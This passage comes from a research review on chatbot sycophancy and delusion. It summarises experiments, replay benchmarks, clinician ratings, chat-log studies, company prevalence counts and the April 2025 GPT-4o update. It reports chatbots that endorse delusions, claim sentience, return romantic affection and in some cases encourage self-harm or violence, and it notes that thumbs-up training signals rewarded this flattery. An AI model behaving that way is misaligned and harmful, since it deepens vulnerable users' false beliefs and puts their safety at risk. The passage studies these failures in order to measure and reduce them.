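A user in this model voices a view only as often as she believes it, so Ruth would mention being a prophet, and give the bot a chance to agree, only about once in a thousand rounds. In the other rounds she would say that she was an ordinary bookkeeper, and a sycophantic bot would agree, which would weaken her suspicion. Even if every reply were sycophantic and the conversation never ended, the chance that she would ever mention being a prophet is only about 0.3%. The model therefore shows how agreement could amplify a suspicion, but it gives little reason to expect induction in someone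 with almost no suspicion. It has no path for transmission, because it contains only one user and the bot has no belief of its own to pass on. The bot also cannot introduce a new idea, as a real chatbot would if it used the word "prophet" first.

The result for low starting beliefs depends heavily on how often people voice them. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that she has cancer may talk about it every night. If Ruth kept returning to the idea because it frightened or thrilled her, and the bot confirmed it every time, 29 replies would be enough, and she could get that many in one long evening.

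Batista and Griffiths analysed a slightly different bot, which gives examples that would be typical if the user's view were correct. They proved that when many rational users trust such a bot, their average confidence in each possible view does not change, although individuals become more and more certain. For example, if 1,000 users each start out 20% confident in an idea, the average will still be 20% after a long conversation, but about 200 of them will be almost certain that the idea is true and 800 almost certain that it is false. A survey that measured only the average would detect no change. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) similarly models a user's opinion as having two stable states, one of them delusional, and studies how it might switch between them.

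### Simulated users who become paranoid

The user in Chandra's model affects the bot only by choosing a side. In a longer conversation, the user's mood might also influence the tone of the bot's replies, which might then influence the user. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) called this "bidirectional belief amplification" and tested it with 300 simulated conversations.

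One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a worker and another played the chatbot. The worker began every conversation by saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch and asking whether this was deliberate. The researchers told the simulated workers to show different degrees of paranoia, and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Each conversation lasted ten turns, and a third copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

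Paranoia in the chatbot's messages predicted paranoia in the worker's next message (coefficient 0.37), and the worker's paranoia predicted the chatbot's (0.45). The analysis controlled for each speaker's earlier paranoia, much like Mehta and colleagues' analysis of real chat logs.

The simulation is better evidence about chatbots than about people. The person is played by a language model instructed to be paranoid, and language models tend to continue whatever tone a conversation already has. A real worker might get bored, ask a colleague about the lunch or be invited the next day. The researchers also assigned the chatbot's persona from the start, to imitate one that might develop over a long exchange, so the simulation doesn't measure how often this happens with ordinary chatbots. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking, but argue that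 the results show the chatbot adapting to paranoia in unhelpful ways.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory on 557 adults recruited online. They showed participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence, which was that all three numbers were even. People usually guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. After each of the first two rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

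The researchers assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot. If someone had guessed "goes up by two", the confirming version might offer 8, 10, 12, and the disconfirming version might offer 2, 8, 14. A third version used a list of random even numbers, whatever the person had guessed. A fourth praised the person's thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to choose. The fifth was the default model, with instructions only to run the task.

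People who received the random sequences found the rule most often, at 29.5%, compared with 14.1% of those with the disconfirming chatbot, 11.8% with the flattering one, 8.4% with the confirming one and 5.9% with the default model. Confidence fell in the two groups with the highest success rates, by 56.8 points with the random sequences and 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot. It rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 points with the default model.

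The default model therefore had much the same effect as a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. It stated nothing false, since the sequences it chose fitted both the guess and the true rule. In this respect it was close to the truthful but selective bot in Chandra's model. The flattering chatbot did no worse than the default model, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the praise.

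The confirming and disconfirming chatbots did not differ significantly in how many people found the rule. The large gap between the default model and the random sequences comes from an exploratory analysis, which makes it weaker evidence. More people failed to give a final confidence rating after random sequences (16%) than after confirming ones (2%), which could distort the comparison of confidence. The task took about five minutes and had nothing to do with participants' lives, so someone who wrongly believed the rule was "goes up by two" had little reason to defend that belief.

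### Political opinions, quarrels and self-image

Other experiments tested beliefs that people care about more. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Participants first rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, and the researchers then assigned them to a chatbot at random, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain and their attitudes more extreme, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbot also made people more likely to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

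Rathje and colleagues attributed the change in people's attitudes to the chatbot's one-sided facts, and their enjoyment to its validation. This fits the rule-discovery experiment, in which selected examples misled people more than praise did. It also suggests that a chatbot could be kind to someone without making her more certain, as long as it did not select evidence to please her.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge their own behaviour. In one of their three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair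 the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imaginary quarrels. It made no significant difference whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or whether participants thought a person had written it.

These experiments compare an agreeable chatbot with one that disagrees or is more critical. Part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people less sure of themselves, and the comparison cannot show what would have happened without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make this objection to Cheng's study in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They also note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, which were not specially instructed to agree or disagree.

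People generally prefer agreement to criticism, but existing chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most people want. Cheng's participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a very sycophantic one 4.47. However, they rated the ordinary model about as highly as the sycophantic versions. When Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot more sycophantic than usual, people found it less useful and enjoyed it less.

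### Trials lasting weeks

Experiments with a single conversation cannot show whether small effects build up. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

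The sycophantic chatbot did not make people significantly more certain of their views than the neutral one did, and it did not lead them to rate themselves more favourably than the average person. This is important evidence against the idea that ordinary users become steadily more convinced with each conversation. However, the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations to build on.

Its clearest effects were on how people felt about their relationships. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with other people. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. If friends' doubts help protect someone from an odd belief, a chatbot that makes friends seem less understanding could weaken that protection. But the difference in satisfaction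 was small, and the trial did not measure whether people stopped listening to their friends.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied warmth instead of agreement. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The warmer versions joked, showed emotion and claimed to have had experiences of their own. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

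People who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and more interest in future AI companionship, even though the chatbot's appeal faded over the month. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. They estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. Neither emotional nor social health differed between the two groups. By contrast, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people who spent longer with a chatbot were slightly lonelier and more dependent on it. But lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more, and randomly assigning people to a warm or cold chatbot avoids this problem.

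Kirk and colleagues' most relevant result is that, after a month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions scored about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, on questions about whether AI systems really are conscious and have feelings. A separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once showed no such difference. This is experimental evidence of common-source spread, since the same kind of chatbot shifted the beliefs of many people who had no contact with each other. It is not evidence of delusion, because most participants still thought that AI was not conscious, and a small shift on an open question is very different from certainty that one's own chatbot has awakened.

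### When chatbots make people less extreme

Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary chatbot advice brought people's choices closer together. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, talked to a chatbot or to no one, and then chose. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but it still narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. A more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it compared with having no chatbot.

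In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the chatbot's facts and counterarguments. Their participants behaved somewhat like the suspicious user in Chandra's model. Those who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than the others did.

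An ordinary chatbot probably misled people in the rule-discovery task because it contributed only a choice of examples, whereas in many of the other decisions it had useful information to offer. A belief such as Ruth's is more like the rule-discovery task, because a chatbot may have a lot of information about investing but has no special information about whether God has chosen her.

Chatbots can also weaken beliefs that people hold firmly. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three exchanges. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Esther Boissin and colleagues found a similar reduction in 2025, whether participants thought they were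 talking to an AI or a human expert.

But the researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory, which an agreeable chatbot would not normally do. In a later study, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and it was about equally persuasive either way. A chatbot can therefore move people away from false beliefs as well as towards them, depending largely on what its developers tell it to do. These studies do not show that the same arguments would work on a delusion. A conspiracy theory usually rests on public claims that a model can check, while a delusion may rest on a feeling that ordinary events carry a private message.

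### Why volunteers reveal little about psychosis

Psychosis is too rare for these trials to rule out a large increase in risk. At a rate of two first episodes per ten thousand people a year, researchers would expect about 0.03 episodes in a group of 2,028 over four weeks. If a chatbot tripled the risk, they would still expect fewer than 0.1, and would most likely see none.

Experimenters also avoid the situations that cause most concern. Cheng and colleagues wrote in a 2025 preprint of their study that they chose relatively minor quarrels to limit participants' distress. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants throughout and limited conversations to a few minutes a day. No ethics committee would let researchers have a sleepless participant talk to a sycophantic chatbot until dawn, the way Ruth did.

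The beliefs in these studies also change easily enough for researchers to detect an effect in a single session, whereas delusions resist evidence. Even the user in Chandra's model is not deluded in this sense. If she became 99% sure of a falsehood and then switched to an impartial bot, three in five of its messages would point to the truth, and she would be back at 50% after about 60 messages on average. A person with a delusion might instead take those messages as evidence that the bot was part of a conspiracy.

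People with psychosis may also weigh evidence differently. Dohnány and colleagues cite research in which people with psychosis tended to form confident beliefs from very little evidence. In Chandra's model, if each confirming message multiplied a user's odds by 3 instead of 1.5, the user's confidence in a belief would rise from 50% to 99% after 5 messages instead of 12. Starting from one in a thousand, reaching 99% would take 11 messages instead of 29. So an effect too small to matter in most volunteers could be dangerous in a few people. But this user would abandon the belief just as quickly after contrary messages, so jumping to conclusions cannot by itself explain why a delusion persists.

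## Tests of how chatbots answer deluded or suicidal users

Researchers can study how a chatbot responds to a deluded or suicidal person without putting anyone at risk, because they need only the chatbot's replies. They either invent a user or replay a real conversation.

In a simulated-user test, a second language model usually plays the user, as in the simulations by Dohnány and colleagues. The simulated user can react to each reply, but it is only as realistic as its instructions. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) instructed the model playing a deluded user to greet validation with excitement or deepening conviction, and never to challenge what the chatbot said about itself. This makes the test hard, but a real user might ask whether the chatbot was only saying what she wanted to hear. To find a convincing simulator, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*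 (2026) had five experts rate the realism of six models without knowing which was which, and then chose Claude Sonnet 5.

In a replay test, researchers give a model part of an existing conversation and have it write the next reply. Every model gets the same history, and the user's messages can come from a real person in trouble.

### Replaying the conversations of 18 people

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) replayed the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The chats come from the collection described in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long. Each user message in a stretch provides one test, in which the model reads the real conversation up to that message and writes a reply. The researchers score the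 reply and discard it, and the next test continues from what the original chatbot wrote.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest and discouraging self-harm. In the earlier work that developed this method, an automated judge agreed with human judges at κ = 0.566, where 1 is complete agreement. GPT-5.1 scored 0.509, and its labels matched those of most of the human judges on about 80% of messages. This agreement is modest, but the people who judged similar messages for Mehta and colleagues did not agree with each other much more.

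The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour. A high figure is bad in the first two columns and good in the third.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 52.3 |
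| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7 | 48.9 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9 | 57.1 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 5.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 37.4 |

Every retested model endorsed fewer delusions than the original chatbots, but this is weak evidence of progress. The researchers had picked these stretches of conversation because the original chatbot behaved badly in them, so almost any new reply would look better. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, endorsed a delusion less than half as often when it answered the same messages again. The original chatbots may also have had instructions or memories of earlier chats that the test leaves out. Comparing the retested models with each other is fairer, and GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o.

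Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than its predecessor. The large Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection for the user or a special bond with them in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Letting a model reason for longer before it replied made no clear difference. In one case, a Qwen model's reasoning included a reminder not to claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but the model then treated the conversation as a story in which it was alive. The user had given no sign of writing fiction and wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's birth.

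Qwen3.5-9B endorsed few delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm. The self-harm figures come from only six people's chats. They count every reply in the selected stretches, including replies to messages that may not have called for discouragement, so a perfect model might score below 100%.

### Does a longer conversation make replies worse?

Moore and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with earlier parts of the conversations restored. When 350 more messages were included, the share of its replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

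One explanation is that the model copies its earlier bad replies, and a longer history contains more of them. The analysis controlled for how often the earlier chatbot replies had shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusional language by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment by about 6, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. "Delusional language" is a broad category, and for GPT-5.4 it consists largely of mystical talk, which appeared in 41.1% of the relevant replies even without the extra messages.

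The rise in failures over self-harm is less certain than the two percentages make it look. The researchers dropped stretches with fewer than 350 earlier messages, so the two figures describe different sets of conversations. People who write hundreds of messages before mentioning suicide may be harder to answer well. Still, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) cites a preregistered study by Kalinich and colleagues that, according to its title, similarly found that the course of a conversation made models worse than clinicians at detecting suicidal thoughts.

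*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, April 2026) reported a more hopeful result. A researcher spent 116 turns playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. GPT-5 played along, took the name "Anima" and claimed to be conscious. The researchers then tested five other models on new messages from Lee, including one in which he proposed to stop his psychiatric medication and another in which he proposed to cut off his family. Each model answered twelve messages with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116, with the earlier turns presented as its own conversation. It answered four more messages with the full history only.

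Human raters, who did not know which model had written a reply, scored it from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and safe behaviour. They agreed well with each other. The models fell into two groups:

| Model (tested December 2025) | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
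| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The same conversation history made one group's replies riskier and the other's safer. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns and then stayed near that level. With no history, GPT-5.2 tended to treat Lee's claims as philosophy or metaphor, but with the history it cited his earlier statements as reasons for concern. Claude Opus 4.5 typically broke off the shared story, apologised for having gone along with it and urged Lee to contact someone he could see in person.

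The two tests start at different points in a conversation, which may explain why these results seem to contradict DelusionEval. Nicholls and colleagues use "no history" to mean a single message, while GPT-5.4 could already read up to 20 messages before Moore and colleagues added any history. Both results could be true of the same model if early messages reveal that the user is unwell and later ones gradually draw the model into the user's story. Claude's safety score fits this pattern, peaking at 2.79 after 50 turns and falling to 2.47 after 116. A few of its last replies accepted Lee's "awakening" as real while trying to stop him from acting on it. GPT-5.2 showed no such decline, though 116 turns may be too few to reveal one.

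The messages differed too, since Lee's were written to alarm a careful reader and many real ones look harmless on their own. In one DelusionEval test, the user's last message was "Of course," and Gemini 3.1 Pro replied with a map of a mystical order that holds the multiverse together. A model that responds well to obvious danger may miss a delusion that has become an ordinary topic of conversation.

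Anthropic's *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2025) supports the same conclusion. The Claude 4.5 models replied appropriately to 98.6–99.3% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. But in a stress test built from real conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, and the best of the three models did so 37% of the time. The stress test measured sycophancy more generally, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a model's replies to single messages do not reliably predict how it will respond late in a long conversation.

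Both teams tested GPT-4o, but Moore and colleagues added earlier messages only for GPT-5.4, which Nicholls and colleagues did not test. Researchers could help show whether length, content or the model explains the difference by giving GPT-5.4 the conversation with Lee, cut off at several points and then extended by a few hundred messages. For now, the safest conclusion is that long conversations can make replies worse but do not always do so.

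### Agreeing with a belief and adding to it

Nicholls and colleagues distinguished two chatbot behaviours that might affect how a belief spreads. Validation means accepting the user's delusion as true, which could amplify it. Elaboration means adding delusional content that the user did not supply, which could shape existing distress or perhaps even induce a belief.

GPT-4o mostly validated, scoring 2.13 for validation and 1.44 for elaboration. Grok did a lot of both. With the full history, Gemini scored 2.67 on each, and its replies often added to the delusion even when they gave sensible advice. For example, it urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, saying this would help him record glitches in the simulation. Lee would have had no reason to follow this advice if he later decided that medication hid the glitches.

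Flattery did not reliably accompany either behaviour. It was absent from some of the most harmful replies and present in some safe ones. This agrees with the experiments in which one-sided examples misled people more than compliments did. A developer could therefore remove the flattery from a chatbot without making it much safer for someone like Lee.

### Clinicians' ratings of replies about suicide

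In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 American therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed, one at a time, seven risk factors such as hopelessness, a stressful event or a past suicide attempt. They rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model.

The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. Only 41% of its replies named a specific service, and only 14% invited the client to keep talking about the problem. These invitations became rarer as the client disclosed more. After a disclosure of past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% at the start of a conversation and 0.8% by the seventh message. The model named the danger in 27% of first replies to clients who mentioned past suicidal thoughts, compared with 85% for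 past self-harm.

Someone who has just revealed something for the first time may take such a reply as a polite way of ending the conversation. The study cannot show how often that happens, since the clients were invented. It also tested only one model, which few people use, and each reply had only one rater. But other tests have found similar gaps. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), an automated judge put half of 90 ratings in the most harmful category because the chatbot had not checked whether the simulated user was suicidal or in immediate danger. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a review, concludes that chatbots often acknowledge risk and supply hotline numbers but don't provide enough continued support. It also reports that ChatGPT was too cautious when it declined to recommend online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts.

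### Scores for the newest models

Neither DelusionEval nor the test by Nicholls and colleagues includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the leading models of December 2026. Older models' scores don't reliably predict how these would score, because some new versions have done better than their predecessors and others have done worse.

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, are more recent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports significant gains on conversations about self-harm in which no single message reveals the danger. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) reports some regressions in replies about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely addressed them by changing the model's standing instructions on claude.ai, but people who use the model through another company's app may not get that protection.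 A later Anthropic system card (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on safety tests that included user wellbeing.

The same model can also behave differently depending on how it is accessed and when it is tested. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT app with the direct connection that developers use. According to Nicholls and colleagues, the study found differences between the two, and one model's safety behaviour reversed when it was retested two months later. Most of the tests described here use the direct connection, but most people at risk presumably use the app.

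### The missing tests of other identity beliefs

The beliefs in these tests are mostly grandiose or mystical. Lee thinks he is an administrator of the simulation, and many of the people in DelusionEval discuss conscious machines or cosmic missions. Records of real use contain similar claims. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes users who said they were time-travellers, divine incarnations or "Galactic Commanders", and an AI that confirmed these claims over 25 to 200 or more exchanges.

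No published test appears to examine how chatbots respond to someone who wonders whether she is several people, or whose body feels wrong with two legs. The closest may be *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025), which included a user who claimed to be dead. The contents list of Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) includes mental health tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, but none on identity. This gap is serious because a new name seems most able to change how people understand themselves when the identity is rare.

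The existing tests would also be poorly suited to scoring such conversations. They reward a model for challenging a belief, which makes sense if the user thinks a demon lives in his mirror. But a person who calls herself plural may be neither deluded nor distressed, and it would be a mistake for a model to treat her as ill.

A better test would measure whether the user or the model introduces the idea. Suppose a simulated user says that she loses hours of the day and finds messages she doesn't remember sending. Researchers could run this conversation a thousand times and count how often the model suggests multiple personalities before she does, how often it mentions alcohol, poor sleep or seizures, and how often it presents any of these explanations as certain. If one model suggested the same rare identity to most of these users and another seldom did, the first would be a plausible common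 source of that belief. Researchers could then repeat the test with a user who already has a name for her experience and is content with it, to see whether the model tries to reinterpret it.

### From a bad reply to a harmed person

In a replay test, the user's messages are already recorded, so each one responds to the original chatbot's reply rather than the tested model's. One DelusionEval user doubted a memory that the chatbot had apparently described. A Grok model explained the doubt away by calling the memory a vision placed there on purpose. Another model might have told him that it had made the memory up, and he might have logged off, argued or felt relieved. The test scores the reply but cannot show how he would have reacted. The tested model also has to continue a conversation that it might never have let go so far.

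Judges also make mistakes. GPT-5.1's errors can't explain the gap between Grok's 62.3% and GPT-5.4's 1.2% for endorsing delusions, but the gap between two Claude models at 11.9% and 12.3% is too small to be meaningful. People find some replies hard to judge too. One of the raters for Kirgis and colleagues first thought that ChatGPT was reinforcing a delusion, then reread the reply and decided that it was only repeating itself in elaborate language. Another noted that GPT-5 consistently corrected a user's false claims but often began with a sentence that seemed to agree with them, which might be the only part the user remembers.

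None of these tests measures how the replies affect users. Someone might ignore a reply that endorses a delusion, or switch from a careful chatbot to a more agreeable one. Nicholls and colleagues could not tell whether Claude's warmth would make a frightened user more willing to accept its corrections or more attached to it.

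## Chat logs, company counts and public posts

Logs of real conversations show how users reacted to a chatbot's replies, which replay tests do not. But researchers have seen very few of these logs, and the companies that hold the rest mostly publish totals.

### Nineteen people's conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by a Stanford-led team, examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Half of their conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One person's logs account for 31% of the messages. GPT-4o was the model for 81% of the messages for which the logs recorded one.

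The team wrote 28 labels, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply them to each message. By this count, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion.

Both figures depend on broad definitions. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, for example by telling someone that his idea could be worth billions. But the team also counted restating what the user had just said as sycophancy. The chatbots did this in 36.3% of messages, and therapists do it too. "Signs of delusion" similarly includes talk of awakening and consciousness. Users clearly expressed a delusional belief in only 15.5% of their messages.

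Gemini also applied the labels more often than human judges did. In a check of 280 randomly chosen messages, each paired with one label, Gemini applied the label to 49 messages and a majority of human judges applied it to 25. The true percentages may therefore be well below the headline figures.

The chatbots often returned users' affection. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high. Odds rise faster than probabilities, so if a chatbot normally expressed romantic interest 10% of the time, multiplying the odds by 7.4 would raise that to 45%. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation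 may have been more likely to become romantic.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and two researchers checked each one. The chatbots acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases, and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9% of cases, or about seven, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. At most 19 people wrote these messages, so a few conversations could change the percentages considerably, but even seven replies that encourage or facilitate self-harm are alarming. One of the 19 participants died by suicide, but a chat log cannot show how far the chatbot contributed. When users wrote about harming other people, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in a third.

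### What a sample chosen for harm cannot show

The team left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the remaining logs were bound to contain many. They also had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether chatbots are more sycophantic toward people who are harmed than toward other users. If chatbots are equally sycophantic toward both, sycophancy alone could not explain what happened to these 19 people, though it might still be dangerous for someone who was already vulnerable.

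Researchers also cannot tell from the logs how common such harm is, or what the users believed before they first used a chatbot. But the logs record chatbots giving these replies to real people in trouble, and researchers can use them to study the order of events within a conversation.

Using logs from the same project, Mehta and colleagues treated each delusional message as making further ones more likely, with an effect that weakens every turn. A user's effect on the chatbot was at first about 4.5 times as strong as the chatbot's effect on the user, but it faded faster, and after about two turns the chatbot's effect was stronger. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest overall. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional and raised the odds for the user's next message by about half. Users therefore tended to start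 the sharp rises in delusional talk, which chatbots then tended to sustain.

Part of this persistence may come from the topic. If a user and a chatbot are writing a mystical book together, both will keep producing mystical sentences, whoever had the idea. But if a chatbot does follow its own earlier replies, starting a new conversation might help more than correcting it in the old one, unless the chatbot also uses past conversations.

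### How often companies see signs of trouble

Companies can search the conversations of people who would never volunteer for a study. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

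To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of warning signs, had outside clinicians review them, and searched real conversations for the signs. The company called the results an initial analysis and warned that its system flags some conversations by mistake. Because the signs are so rare, even a few mistakes can greatly distort the estimates. Suppose that 2 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system finds both but wrongly flags 5 others. It would report a rate of 0.07% instead of 0.02%. The system could also miss people who describe a delusion calmly or use a euphemism for suicide.

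The estimates also say nothing about cause, since some people have psychosis or suicidal thoughts before they ever use a chatbot.

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. It did not give the original rate, which could have fallen from 30% of replies to about 10%, or from 1% to about a third of 1%. Clinicians' ratings are more informative. They judged that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI cautioned that its later measurements might not be comparable with these because it was still revising its definitions.

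*Who's in Charge?*, by Anthropic researchers and two outside colleagues, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest. It found a severe risk that Claude's replies would distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In about one in 2,100 (0.048%), the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users thanked Claude for opening their eyes, some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most expressed no regret.

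The closeness of Anthropic's 0.076% to OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms, while Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot's replies were the problem. Many of Anthropic's cases also had nothing to do with psychosis. The most common subject was another person's thoughts or feelings, as when Claude told a user that someone was clearly a narcissist. The ratings are imprecise too. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a model that called many moderate cases severe could still pass this check.

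The study found that Claude seldom invented the false belief in these conversations. Typically, a user raised a suspicion, asked Claude to confirm it, and built on it after Claude did. This looks like amplification, but the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether an earlier chat had suggested the idea.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when Claude's replies risked distorting their view of reality, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Training a model to earn more of these ratings could therefore make the problem worse.

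### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI did something similar on 25 April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Users soon shared examples of its absurd praise, and the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It later explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

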